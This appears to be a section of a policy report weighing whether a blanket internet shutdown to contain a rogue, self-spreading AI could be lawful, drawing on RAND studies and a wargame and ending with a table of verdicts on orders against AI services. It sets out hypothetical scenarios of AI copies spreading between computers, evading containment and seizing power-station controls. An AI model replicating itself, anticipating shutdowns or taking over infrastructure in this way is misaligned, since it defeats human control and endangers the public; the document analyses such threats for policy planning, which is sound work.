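### Cutting the internet to contain an AI that has spread

The last order is a blanket shutdown. Suppose copies of an AI system are spreading from computer to computer, and a government orders every network in the country to disconnect.

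In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compares a worldwide internet shutdown with two other extreme measures: high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics, and specialised AI tools that would hunt down the rogue system. He doubts that any of them would reliably defeat an AI that had spread around the world, and finds that they would risk severe collateral damage.

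A global cut would be very difficult because no single authority controls the internet, and thousands of separate operators would have to disconnect at about the same time. If a few large countries refused, the AI could keep running and communicating there. A national cut is easier, as Iran showed in 2026, but most countries do not have a state-run gateway like Iran's. If a government cut only foreign connections, an AI could still spread over the domestic network.

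Disconnecting servers also does not delete the copies on them, which keep running and can spread again when the servers come back online. Disconnection would help only if engineers used the time to find and remove the copies, which they would have to do without email, remote access or software updates.

Another RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), indicates how unprepared a government might be. In an exercise run four times, players acted as senior US security officials during an enormous cyberattack. After a week of game time, they learned that AI agents spreading out of anyone's control were responsible. Many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan made beforehand for identifying infected systems and shutting them down, along with secure communications and backup systems for essential services.

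The players also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. If a government cut its own internet because of a rogue AI and then discovered that a foreign army was behind the attack, it would have disabled its own communications at the start of a war. The exercise cannot show how likely any of this is, since its designers decided how far the AI had spread. But its experienced players asked for the ability to switch off particular systems, a much narrower power than a blanket shutdown.

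#### Could an extreme threat justify it?

OHCHR says blanket shutdowns can never be justified. The argument for an exception is that the office reached this view by studying governments that faced protests, elections and exams, none of which threatened millions of lives. Article 19(3) requires a government to weigh harm against benefit, and it does not class any measure as always too harmful. The right to life also supports an exception, since a state can never suspend it.

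This argument can look strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a week without the internet would kill 2,000 people, mostly because ambulances would come late and hospital systems would fail. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI will kill a million people if the internet stays on, and that, if so, the cut would have a one-in-twenty chance of preventing those deaths. On average, the cut would prevent 5,000 deaths and cause 2,000. If the million people died, it would be hard to justify to their families that the cut was rejected because a UN report had ruled it out.

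The best reply is that nobody would know those numbers, and a flat ban protects people from officials who misjudge them or lie. An official with a frightening briefing and an hour to decide could not tell a one in twenty chance of success from one in a hundred. At one in a hundred, the cut would save 1,000 lives on average and still kill 2,000 people. A rogue AI would also be a convenient pretext for a shutdown, because almost nobody could check the claim with the network down.

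A second reply is that a blanket shutdown tends to be either unnecessary or useless, whether or not governments can be trusted. If engineers know which machines the AI is on, they can disconnect those machines and leave everyone else online. If they don't know, they cannot remove the copies, and the AI may resume when the network returns.

Supporters of an exception need a case between the two, and they can construct one. Suppose that hidden copies of an AI on thousands of unknown computers are taking over the controls of power stations across the country in midwinter, and that they have to communicate constantly to do this. Disconnecting the power stations from the operators' network would not work, because the operators need that network to keep the grid stable for the next six hours, until they have switched to a separate backup. The AI reaches the network through the public internet,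 which does not carry the operators' own traffic. A six-hour shutdown of the public internet would stop the attack, and no smaller measure would.

Article 19(3) probably would not forbid that cut, so OHCHR's "never" slightly overstates what the treaty says. But the example needs a good deal of luck to work, because the AI must depend on the public internet, the operators must not depend on it, and the engineers must know both facts during the attack. A country that built the backup in advance would not need the cut.

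"Never" is still a sensible rule for officials to plan by, because it makes them prepare ways to isolate a data centre or a power station. If a legislature created a standing power to cut the whole internet in case of a rogue AI, a government would be far more likely to misuse it than to need it. If the extreme case arose, the government should proclaim an emergency, formally derogate, restore the network within hours and defend its decision in court. It should expect to lose unless it can prove that the threat was real and the cut worked.

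The order has a permitted aim but does poorly on the other five requirements. Few countries have a law that clearly authorises a total cut for this purpose, and no country has authority over other countries' networks. Given the findings of Vermeer and the RAND exercises, a government could not show that the cut would work. A judge could approve the order in advance if someone reached her before the phones failed. Hospitals would badly need a warning, but an AI that reads the news would receive the same warning and could spread further before the cut. Courts could award compensation afterwards, but it would come too late for people who had died waiting for an ambulance.

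The table lists the verdicts on all the orders. Those on the two hypothetical orders assume the facts given above.

| Order | Clear law | Necessary for a permitted aim | Proportionate | Independent approval | Advance notice | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to OpenAI's agents (hypothetical) | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if limited to the agents | Achievable | Public does not need it | Yes |
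| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Partly | No | Yes for OpenAI, unclear for users |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably, with regular review | Partly | No | Yes for DeepSeek, unclear for users |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | Available but untested |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Probably | No | To the companies only | Available but untested |
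| Fable 5, United States, 2026 | Probably not | Not shown | Probably not | No | No | Available but too slow |
| Cutting a whole country's internet (hypothetical) | Rarely | Not shown | No, except perhaps in an extreme case | Possible | Could defeat the order | Only afterwards |
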